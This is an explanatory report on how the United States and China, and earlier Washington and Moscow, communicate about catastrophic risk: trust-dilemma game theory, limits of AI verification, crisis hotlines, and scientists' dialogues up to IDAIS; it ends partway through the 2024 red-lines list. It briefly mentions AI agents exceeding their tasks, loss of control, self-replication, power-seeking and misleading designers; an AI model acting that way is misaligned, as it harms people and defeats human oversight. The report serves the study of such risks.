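# Communication and coordination on frontier AI risk between rival states that do not trust each other

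## Why rivals talk about AI risk, and what they can do without verification

Rival governments that distrust each other use talks, warnings, promises and safety measures to try to keep frontier AI from harming them both. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The most important rivals are the United States and China, which *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes as the two leading countries in AI investment, research and deployment. Each government treats a lead in AI as a matter of national security. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, and the two countries have no agreed way to check what the other is building.

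Rival states have reasons to talk despite their distrust, because some dangers of AI cross borders. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision, breaks into a power grid's control systems and the grid fails. A criminal gang may have sent the agent, or it may have gone beyond a harmless task. The affected government could still mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack by its rival and strike back. An agent that goes beyond its task is a small case of loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it. A large case would threaten every country, including the one that built the system.

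Rivals also share a worry about misuse by non-state groups, such as terrorists using a model to help make a biological weapon. Semafor reported in May 2026 that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had named keeping models away from non-state actors as the aim of the dialogue Washington was planning with Beijing. Military use is a separate danger. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) considers a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. It argues that if one country came close to building a system that could disable another's nuclear forces, the threatened country might attack the other's data centres before the system was ready.

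Both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, a summit statement that acknowledges possible catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control. They agree on paper that the dangers exist, but it is much less settled what either government should do about them when it cannot see what the other is doing.

### Channels, tracks and measures

A channel is any standing arrangement through which two rivals can exchange messages, from a telephone line to a yearly meeting. Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track I talks are between officials. Track II talks bring together private experts, such as scientists, who can try out ideas without binding their governments. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and private experts.

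A unilateral measure is a step that one side takes without waiting for the other to agree or reciprocate. A confidence-building measure reduces fear and misreading without limiting weapons or technology. One example is the Open Skies Treaty, under which members flew unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. Verification means independently checking that the other side is doing what it said it would.

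*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes coordination, in which the parties pursue a common goal separately and in parallel, from collaboration, in which they do the work jointly. Rivals can coordinate while keeping their laboratories closed to each other.

### Why AI is hard to verify

Nuclear inspectors can measure physical things. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, they used a detector that picked up neutrons from the warheads to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), which recounts the case, finds no comparable way to detect harmful behaviour in an AI system before it appears. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it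 learned in training, can copy or alter them, and a developer can train a model in secret, as *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out. An inspection thorough enough to verify compliance would also expose secrets. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) calls this the trade-off between transparency and security. A visit that confirms that a base holds no forbidden weapons, for example, may also teach the visitor how to attack the base. The paper finds this trade-off in virtually every arms negotiation between the Cold War superpowers, and most of the resulting agreements covered only arms that each side could monitor on its own. An inspector in an AI laboratory would be close to model weights that a rival would want to steal.

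Researchers disagree about how much of this engineers could overcome. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into confirming that declared uses of large computing clusters are what their owners claim and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. It describes six layers of checks, including security features inside chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage. States could start on the layers that rely on people fairly soon, but the hardware layers will probably remain open to evasion until much more research is done.

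*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more optimistic, and concludes that many agreements could be verified even at short notice, given political will and some participation by the monitored countries. Katzke and Futerman add that a superintelligence project would need data centres too large to hide. Working out what the thousands of chips inside are computing is harder than finding the data centres, and the United States and China have no agreed system for doing it.

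### To race or to restrain

A small game shows what governments lose when they cannot verify each other's actions. Two governments, A and B, each choose to race or to restrain their AI programme, say by holding back a dangerous kind of training. Neither knows the other's choice when it makes its own. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
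|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A should restrain if it expects B to restrain, since 4 beats 3, and race if it expects B to race, since 2 beats 0. Usually A will be unsure. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B restraining. Restraint then gives A an expected payoff of 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*, and racing gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Restraint does at least as well when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3. A government that puts the chance at 60 per cent expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so it races, although it would much prefer that both sides restrain.

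Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) ranks the outcomes of an AI race in the same order, with 5 for each side if neither races, 3 for a lone racer and 0 for its rival. Katzke and Futerman also think a trust dilemma is the right model for superintelligence. They conclude that the worse a race would be for everyone compared with joint restraint, the less certain each side needs to be that the other will hold back. With the earlier payoffs, for example, if fear of losing control raised the value of joint restraint from 4 to 10, the threshold would drop from 2/3 to 2/9.

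If the gain from racing alone rises from 3 to 5 while joint restraint stays at 4, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If B restrains, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by restraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by restraining. A does better by racing whatever B does, and no value of *p* can change that. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, when they could have had 4 by restraining.

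Much of the argument over AI restraint is about which of these games the governments are in. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the choice with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe from racing. In the model, the game depends mainly on how bad each state thinks an uncontrolled superintelligence would be and how much the winner of the race would gain.

- When the feared cost is very high, both states pause out of self-interest.
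- At intermediate levels they can land in a trust dilemma.
- When fear of the rival's lead outweighs fear of catastrophe, both race, and the danger of this is greatest when they are nearly level.
- In a lopsided case the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost is rising, and cite expert statements, government actions and opinion polls. The polls are weak evidence of what government leaders believe. When asked about pausing dangerous AI development, US Vice President JD Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026). A politician could give that answer in either game.

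### What a promise is worth

In the trust dilemma, each side could try to reassure the other by promising restraint. Economists call such messages cheap talk, which *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines as costless, non-binding and impossible to verify. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that players learn nothing from an agreement reached this way about what they will do. A side that secretly means to race gets 3 if its rival restrains and only 2 if its rival races, so it will promise restraint to encourage the rival to restrain. A side that honestly means to restrain makes the same promise, so the promise is weak evidence of what either will do.

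Farrell and Rabin accepted the logic but still suspected that talk would help a good deal. A state that promises restraint has a reason to keep its word if it thinks the other side believes the promise, because restraint then has a payoff of 4 and racing has a payoff of 3.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested the disagreement with 252 people in Barcelona, nearly all students, who played for small sums. One of the games had the same 2/3 threshold as the table above. When one player sent a written note of intent and then chose a move, both players cooperated in 84 per cent of rounds, compared with 21 per cent without notes. The notes were almost useless in a prisoner's dilemma, where 79 per cent of senders announced cooperation but both players cooperated in only about 2 per cent of rounds.

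The timing of messages also mattered. In a version with a higher threshold, joint cooperation was 88 per cent when senders wrote before choosing, but only 38 per cent when everyone knew that the sender had already chosen. A government that has visibly started to race should similarly expect rivals to trust its promises less.

Talk helped less in other laboratory experiments. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, let both players send messages in a game with Aumann's structure. By Charness's account, their players announced cooperation 81 per cent of the time but chose it only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent when they could not send messages. Students playing for small sums are in a very different position from governments with secret programmes, but the experiments do show that a self-serving promise can sometimes carry information.

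*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) offers an explanation for why a government would believe a rival that has every reason to sound peaceful, and *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) restates it more simply. In the model, each government knows how much it wants to arm but has to guess how much its rival does. A few governments would arm whatever happened. Slightly less aggressive governments arm because they might be facing one of those, others arm for fear of them in turn, and the fear can spread until everyone arms, including those that wanted peace.

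Messages can stop the spread. Moderately tough governments care most about knowing what the other side will do, so they do best by sending a hawkish message, which leaves no doubt about what will follow. A conciliatory message must then come from either a peaceable government or a very aggressive one posing as peaceable. If very aggressive governments are rare enough, peaceable ones will risk trusting it, and the probability of an arms race can fall from one to nearly zero. Trust can be misplaced, however. Baliga and Sjöström cite the naval accord of 1935, which limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British, and note that Hitler signed treaties he did not intend to respect. Talk also does not help if both sides are known to prefer arming whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

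### Three classes of measure

Governments rarely face one grand choice between racing and restraint. They decide on particular measures, and the same arithmetic applies to each.

Some measures are **worth taking whatever the rival does**. If the lone restrainer's payoff in the table is 3 instead of 0, restraint gives 4 against 3 for racing when the rival restrains, and 3 against 2 when the rival races, so the decision no longer depends on *p*. Likely examples are guarding model weights against theft and, in nuclear history, permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without a code from higher authority. A government needs no promise from its rival before adopting such a measure, though talks may help the idea spread.

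Other measures are **worth taking if the rival probably does the same**. These have the payoffs of the trust dilemma, so a government must judge whether *p* is above the threshold. Baker and colleagues describe how a state that restrains itself alone can accept a disadvantage and leave the world hardly safer, because a careless rival's system still goes out of control or helps terrorists. Channels and promises matter most for these measures because they can raise *p*, as can a record of kept promises. People within one government may estimate *p* very differently. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor in 2026 that he was not sure China was a trustworthy partner, and anyone who shares that doubt will turn down measures that a more hopeful colleague would accept.

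The remaining measures are **worth taking only if each side can check the other's compliance**. A promise is not enough, because racing alone yields 5. Suppose a restraining government has a probability *q* of catching a secret race in time to start racing itself, which leaves both sides with 2. Cheating then has an expected payoff of 5(1 − *q*) + 2*q*, or 5 − 3*q*, which is less than the 4 from honest restraint when *q* is above 1/3. Imperfect inspection can therefore be enough to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Each side still needs some trust in the other. At a *q* of 1/2, for example, each must put the chance of the other's restraint at 2/3 or more.

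It is difficult to catch a violation in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a mutual pause in frontier AI during which both countries keep accumulating computing power, so a secret advance takes less and less time to succeed. In the worked example, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a halted leader if it began cheating at the start of the pause, but under six months if it began two years later. The two countries can sustain the agreement through month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out the agreement from the first day. Gan presents these figures as a scenario, not as estimates of real capabilities. If the mechanism is right, inspectors who are fast enough when a pause begins may be too slow before it ends.

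## Crisis hotlines: Washington and Moscow, Washington and Beijing

A hotline is a channel governments keep open for urgent messages in a crisis. It doesn't limit weapons or require inspectors, so rivals can set one up even when they distrust each other. Washington and Moscow opened one in 1963, and their leaders used it during two Middle East wars. Washington and Beijing agreed on their first in 1998 and have added others since, but in most of their crises Beijing has been slow to answer or has refused to answer.

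### The missile crisis and the 1963 line

In October 1962 the United States blockaded Cuba to make the Soviet Union remove nuclear missiles from the island. President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, negotiated through ordinary diplomatic channels, which were dangerously slow. On 26 October Khrushchev sent a 3,000-word settlement offer. According to Crypto Museum, a website on the history of cipher machines, the Americans took about 12 hours to receive, decode, translate and interpret it. Moscow broadcast a tougher demand the next morning, before Washington had answered the first message. When Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, he announced it over Radio Moscow, as DW's *Ukraine war* recounts.

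A presidential task force had already recommended a direct line, but the military and the State Department did not approve, according to Gale's *U.S.-Soviet Communication Link Turns 60*. Both governments included better communication between leaders in their 1962 disarmament proposals, though Moscow would not separate it from the rest of its programme. After the crisis, Washington suggested measures that the two sides could adopt one at a time. On 20 June 1963 they signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that set up the link. Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward". The line opened on 30 August.

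The link between Washington and Moscow used teleprinters, machines that type out text sent by telegraph, rather than the red telephone usually shown in films. An American message went first to the Pentagon's command centre, where operators typed it onto punched tape, according to what appears to be a 1963 press report on the blog Dead Presidents Daily (2007). It then travelled in code along a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier served as a backup.

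Washington sent its messages in English and Moscow in Russian, and the receiving side translated them. Each leader could choose exact words without relying on a hurried translation by his own staff, and the other side's experts could work from the original. Written messages also gave both leaders time to think before replying. Each government prepared the key tapes for the messages it would send and gave copies to the other's embassy, so neither had to reveal the ciphers it used elsewhere.

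Under the memorandum, each government had to keep its end of the link working continuously and deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader. Operators tested the line every hour with harmless text, according to Today in History's *Red Phone Connects Superpowers*. The first American test was the typing exercise about a quick brown fox, and the first Soviet one described the sun setting over Moscow. With hourly tests, operators would normally discover a fault in time to repair it before anyone needed the line.

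### The 1967 war

War broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours on 5 June 1967. At 7:59 that morning, Washington received a message from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. It was the first substantive message on the hotline, according to the State Department's *217. Editorial Note*. President Lyndon Johnson approved a reply at 8:47. Moscow received it at 8:59, an hour after Kosygin's message reached Washington, according to notations in the State Department's *159. Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*.

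Most of that hour was spent deciding what to write. *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*, a State Department collection of documents, shows that on another evening of the war a Soviet message took three minutes to arrive, but Johnson's answer left more than two hours later, after he had met his advisers in the Situation Room. On the last day, a message from Kosygin left Moscow at 8:48 a.m. and Johnson had a translation by 9:05, according to State Department records. The Soviets also wanted to know that they were dealing with the president himself. Ambassador Llewellyn Thompson recalled in the State Department's *245. Memorandum of Conversation* that they asked more than once when Johnson would be at the machine.

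The line probably prevented at least one misunderstanding. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft toward the scene. Johnson used the line to tell Kosygin that the aircraft were only going to investigate. In the official US history that accompanies the 1963 memorandum, messages about fleet movements in the Mediterranean are the main example of the line's value.

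But the line did not stop the fighting, and it carried threats as well as reassurance. JTA's *'Reader's Digest' Reports Kosygin Hot Line Pressure on LBJ* (1968) summarises a magazine article that drew on interviews with participants. According to the article, Moscow pressed Johnson to halt the Israeli advance and indicated that it was prepared to risk nuclear war. The exchange was easier because both governments wanted the hostilities to end and said so in their first messages.

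### Duties to warn

The 1963 memorandum gave each leader a way to send a message but no duty to send one. The two governments added some duties on 30 September 1971, in the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War. Each promised to notify the other in three situations:

- **A nuclear accident.** If an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war, the parties must notify each other immediately. The weapon's owner must also try to make it harmless or destroy it.
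- **A confusing warning.** If a country's missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or show signs of interference, it must notify the other immediately when this could create a risk of war.
- **A missile test.** A country must give advance notice of any planned launch that will travel beyond its own territory toward the other.

The agreement made the hotline the main route for urgent notices. It provided for no inspections, and each side judged for itself whether an incident was dangerous enough to report, so a government could try to hide an embarrassing accident. But hiding one was risky, because the other side might detect it anyway and mistake it for an attack. The existing duty to report also made it easier to send a warning, since an official could present it as routine compliance rather than a confession.

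A channel used only for accidents may sit idle for years, because accidents are rare. In September 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each capital, staffed around the clock. The centres opened in April 1988 and took over the notices of missile launches. Arms control treaties then required many more notices, such as reports that a country had moved a missile or destroyed a launcher. Under New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, the two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notifications between 2011 and early 2023.

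The centres have no role in managing crises, which the two governments left to the leaders' line and to diplomats. They are valuable because staff at each end routinely read and answer the rival's messages. When Russia suspended New START in February 2023, relations were very bad, but it said it would continue to announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

### The lines between Washington and Beijing

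Washington and Beijing announced a secure telephone link between their presidents in April 1998, two years after a military confrontation over Taiwan. President Bill Clinton soon used it to ask the Chinese president, Jiang Zemin, to help dissuade Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons, according to RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore. Pakistan tested them anyway. After years of negotiation, the two governments agreed on a link between their defence ministries in February 2008, and they added video in 2015.

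*Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reviews what happened when American officials tried to reach China in a crisis. The table below follows that account, with details of the 2023 call from Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline during the spy balloon* (2023).

| Date | Incident | American approach | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1999 | US aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake | Clinton calls Jiang | Jiang refuses the call for several days |
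| April 2001 | A US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collide | The US ambassador calls the foreign ministry | The ministry answers after 12 hours |
| December 2016 | A Chinese vessel seizes a US underwater drone | The Americans ask for it back by radio | The vessel's crew acknowledges the messages, then ignores them |
| Autumn 2020 | Beijing fears a US attack before the presidential election | General Mark Milley calls his counterpart on the defence line | The counterpart takes the call |
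| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives, visits Taiwan | Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin try their counterparts | Neither gets through |
| February 2023 | A US fighter shoots down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States | Austin calls on the defence line within hours | Defence Minister Wei Fenghe declines |

This record comes mainly from American officials, and not every case in it is an unanswered hotline. The defence line did not exist in 1999 or 2001, and in 2001 the ambassador was telephoning a ministry. The line apparently played no part in the 2016 incident either. After the balloon, though, the breakdown went beyond one missed call, and Austin did not have another substantive talk with a Chinese defence minister until April 2024, 14 months later. Robertson (2024), in *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening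 of talks*, reported that talk as part of a wider thaw.

The defence line also works differently from the one between Washington and Moscow. One capital requests a call or video conference between senior officials, and the other has 48 hours or more to respond, according to an Associated Press story in The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper. Officials may talk at once if they wish. Wei was not obliged to take Austin's call within hours, even though the Americans believed that the two countries had set up the line for just this kind of incident.

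### Why Beijing does not answer

Freeman and McFarland argue that Chinese leaders see hotlines as encouraging risky behaviour by making it safer. US ships and aircraft operate close to China, and Beijing wants them to stop. If a phone call can smooth over a collision, American commanders have less reason to keep their distance. Michael Green, a former White House adviser on Asia, gave a similar explanation in the Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*, saying Beijing was wary of anything that might normalise behaviour it considers provocative.

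The worry is coherent, because a hotline could make each encounter safer and still lead to more clashes. Suppose that one close encounter in 100 leads to a clash without a hotline, and one in 200 with a working one. On average, 200 encounters without the hotline would produce two clashes, and so would 400 encounters with it. The hotline would therefore make clashes more frequent if it encouraged American forces to more than double their operations. Freeman and McFarland offer no evidence that hotlines have had this effect, but believing that they do would be enough to make Chinese officials reluctant to answer.

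This explanation fits the 2001 collision and Pelosi's visit reasonably well, but it fits the embassy bombing and the 2023 balloon incident badly. Taking Clinton's call would hardly have encouraged the Americans to bomb another embassy, and in 2023 the aircraft that had strayed was China's.

The need for approval from the top better explains the delays. As Freeman and McFarland describe it, the Chinese system passes orders down more easily than information up, and a junior official who talks to a foreign government risks being accused of foreign influence. Nobody wants to speak to Washington until the leadership has consulted the relevant parts of the party and state and settled on a response, which may take days. The delays of 12 hours in 2001 and several days in 1999 are consistent with this.

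China's defence ministry gave a political reason for refusing Austin's call, saying the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue. That looks more like a deliberate signal than a problem of approval. Chinese strategists write about crises as chances to show resolve and gain bargaining power, and Beijing tends to suspend military contacts during a crisis and negotiate their return afterwards. It has also withheld contact in calmer times. In November 2024 the Chinese defence minister declined to meet Austin, according to *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024).

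Beijing is also selective about hotlines with its neighbours. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* reports that Beijing has repeatedly avoided using its hotline with the Philippines, a US ally, but has agreed to set one up with Vietnam's navy. This pattern suggests that Beijing does not object to hotlines in general.

Chinese scholars put more weight on the balance of power. Hu Bo of Peking University contends that Washington and Moscow were military equals, while China is weaker than the United States and cannot be as open when negotiating crisis arrangements with it. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University argues that Beijing cares more about building retaliatory forces and keeping them secret than about reassurance. Both positions are reasonable for the weaker side, which may deter a stronger rival partly by leaving it unsure what would happen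 next. Beijing also holds that the danger comes from Washington's refusal to respect China's political system and "core interests", which a hotline cannot fix.

Other Chinese experts are more worried by the silence. Zhang Tuosheng argues that the lack of crisis management frameworks makes military conflict more likely, according to CSIS's *Don't Blink*.

Outsiders cannot easily tell these explanations apart, because the call goes unanswered whether an official lacks permission to answer or a leader is sending a message by not answering. A ministry can also later give a principled reason for a silence that began as confusion. The most useful clue is the 2020 call, when Beijing thought an American attack might be imminent and Milley called to reassure it. In 2023 Washington wanted to explain itself, but Beijing apparently saw little danger in waiting. One successful call is weak evidence, but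 it suggests that Beijing answers when it is afraid, and that Washington should not count on an answer when Beijing does not share its fear.

### Military contacts since the September 2026 summit

In November 2025 US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that he and China's defence minister, Dong Jun, had agreed to set up military channels to "deconflict and de-escalate" problems, The Watch reported. Freeman and McFarland called such announcements a ritual unlikely to have any practical effect. Contacts did increase over the following months. In December Alvaro Smith, the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary for China, held two days of policy talks with a Chinese general (Department of War, *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks*). In July 2026 Smith described a "once-broken" military channel under repair and said he hoped communication would last "regardless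 of broader strategic dynamics" (*DASW Smith Remarks On U.S.-China Defense Relations at the PRC Embassy*).

President Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026. The Chinese and U.S. militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent: Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). The two governments also agreed to set up a separate channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

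A joint working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Cynthia Carras of the Department of War and Senior Colonel Wang Wei led the talks, which covered additional channels and quicker ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026) quotes a Chinese defence spokesperson, Chen Xi, as saying afterwards that China "values strategic communication with the U.S. military". That is much warmer than the defence ministry's language in 2023, but a friendly statement is easy to make in a calm month.

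The memorandum has moved slowly. This time the reported obstacle is in Washington, where divisions within the US administration were holding up the talks, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by Dmitry Tserkovny (2026) in the Russian magazine *Profil*. Negotiators hoped to finish before a summit in Shenzhen. President Donald Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, according to China Military's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In the same week, officers from both sides reviewed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, Global Times reported in *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). By early December, neither government had announced that the militaries had signed the memorandum.

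### What gets a line answered

The teleprinter in Moscow printed Johnson's messages whether or not anyone in the Kremlin wanted to talk. The US-China defence line works only if a senior official agrees to talk, and that official can wait or decline. Christian Ruhl, a risk researcher whom Freeman and McFarland cite, proposes a text hotline on which the receiving side can acknowledge a message without replying to it. A duty officer could then confirm that a warning had arrived while the leaders decided how to answer. This would suit a system that bars individual officials from real-time talks with foreigners. It would help less with deliberate silence, since a leader who wanted to send a signal by staying silent could order the duty officer not to acknowledge anything.

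**Agreed triggers** for notification make it harder for a state to excuse staying silent. The 1971 agreement required Washington and Moscow to notify each other of planned missile launches toward the other's country, whatever the state of relations. China and the United States have had a non-binding understanding since 2014 to notify each other of major military activities. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants a more specific arrangement for AI, with contact points, classes of incident and emergency procedures agreed in advance. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), he says such a system would not require the two sides to trust each other first.

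The US-China lines most obviously lack **routine traffic**. The risk reduction centres gave American and Russian staff thousands of routine messages to handle. By contrast, RSIS mentions holiday greetings among the known uses of the US-China hotlines. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular contact before an emergency. Advance notices of missile tests would be an obvious start, but they would require more openness than Wu thinks Beijing wants.

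Finally, a channel needs to **survive a suspension of official contacts**, which has been Beijing's usual response to a crisis. Freeman and McFarland recommend quiet channels that neither government has much reason to cancel. They cite as a precedent the regular talks that Washington and Beijing held from the 1950s, when the two governments did not recognise each other. The meetings were reportedly little more than structured shouting matches, yet some credit them with reducing the risk of war at several points. Private contacts can also help. Milley's call in 2020 succeeded partly because unofficial go-betweens had already told the Pentagon what Beijing feared.

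## Meetings between leading scientists: from Pugwash to the International Dialogues on AI Safety

Scientists from rival countries have often kept talking when their governments would not. In these unofficial "Track II" meetings, they can try out an idea that would look like an offer if a diplomat raised it. They can also settle technical questions that officials dispute. Some later advise leaders or take office, and they bring what they heard with them.

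### Pugwash and missile defence

In July 1957, twenty-two scientists and scholars from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, to discuss the danger of nuclear war. The meetings became a regular series. Participants attended as individuals, although those from the Soviet Union needed their government's permission to travel.

Historians have closely studied one debate from these meetings because it seems to have changed Soviet policy. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union was building interceptors to protect Moscow from missiles, and Soviet officials saw nothing wrong with a purely defensive weapon. Some American scientists thought such defences were dangerous. For example, if Moscow had 200 missiles and an American first strike would destroy 160 of them, the other 40 could still ruin American cities, so Washington would have a strong reason not to strike. If the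 United States then built interceptors that could stop 36 missiles, only four would get through, and a first strike would look much less suicidal. To get 40 through again, Moscow would need 380 missiles, assuming the strike still destroyed four-fifths of them. Washington could respond by building more interceptors, which would continue the arms race.

Jack Ruina, a former head of the Pentagon's research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann took this argument to a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964. Most of the Soviet participants rejected it. The discussion continued in a smaller Soviet-American study group that the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty had organised. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, led the Soviet side. When the group met in Moscow in December 1967, the Americans found their hosts much more receptive.

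The Soviet leadership moved more slowly. In June 1967 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the same argument to Premier Alexei Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey, and Kosygin rejected it angrily. A year later Moscow agreed to discuss limits on both offensive and defensive missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited each country to two defended sites, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. Henry Kissinger, who had attended some of the scientists' meetings as a Harvard professor, oversaw the American side of the negotiations as national security adviser.

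Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), a history of these contacts, gives the scientists a good deal of credit. Evangelista argues that the centralised Soviet system made it hard for outside ideas to get in, but easy for them to become policy once they reached the top leaders, to whom senior members of the Academy had access. Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) similarly argues that American experts developed the theory of arms control and then spread it to their Soviet colleagues.

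The change also has other possible explanations. Washington announced its own missile defence system in September 1967, and Moscow had reason to fear a race against a richer rival. The Soviet system was expensive, and missiles with several warheads could overwhelm it. In July 1967 the Soviet bomb designer Andrei Sakharov, who did not attend the Pugwash meetings, urged his country's leaders to accept a mutual limit. Most likely, the American programme gave Moscow a motive to negotiate, and the scientists at the meetings had already supplied the argument for limiting defences.

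### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

A project in the 1980s gave governments measurements as well as arguments. The Reagan administration opposed a complete ban on nuclear tests, arguing partly that nobody could verify one. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, had suspended his country's tests in August 1985. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed that each side's scientists would monitor the other country's main test site. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the American group, arranged the project with Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy who advised Gorbachev.

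By July, American seismologists were recording at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, about 200 kilometres from the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk. They added stations at Bayanaul and Karasu, and the partners set up three more around the Nevada test site. Seismometers record ground vibrations, which have a different pattern in an underground explosion than in an earthquake.

But when Moscow resumed nuclear testing in February 1987, it had the Americans switch off their instruments during the explosions. In September 1987 the scientists set off chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tons, about a thousandth as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and the stations recorded them. The hard rock of Kazakhstan carried the signals with little loss, so instruments inside the country could pick up much smaller tests than distant instruments could.

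For governments, the politics mattered at least as much as the seismology. Moscow had resisted foreign inspection for decades before it let Americans install equipment near one of its most secret sites. In 1988 the two governments ran an official experiment in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The Reagan administration used it mainly to promote measurement with a cable in the ground close to the bomb, rather than the private scientists' seismic method, but those scientists had already shown that such visits were possible. The official work led to verification rules for a treaty limiting the size of tests, which came into force in 1990.

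### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The closest counterpart to Pugwash in AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, or IDAIS. Four computer scientists started the series in 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The non-profit Safe AI Forum runs the series and takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, an overview on the website of the research group FAR.AI.

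Scientists from China and the West met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023 and issued a joint statement. Its 19 signatories were mostly academics, and none worked for a leading AI company. They asked governments to require registration of powerful models and independent audits, and asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also wanted red lines that, if crossed, would trigger the immediate shutdown of a system and all its copies, but they did not say what the lines should be. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) contains the full text. The organisers released the statement on the eve of the Bletchley summit, where China and the United States both signed the declaration on AI risks. Officials had been preparing that summit for months, so the scientists can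 claim little credit for the declaration.

**Beijing, March 2024.** The second meeting drew about two dozen signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and China's former vice foreign minister Fu Ying. Industry was better represented, with Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) named five things that no AI system should do or be able to do:

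- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines

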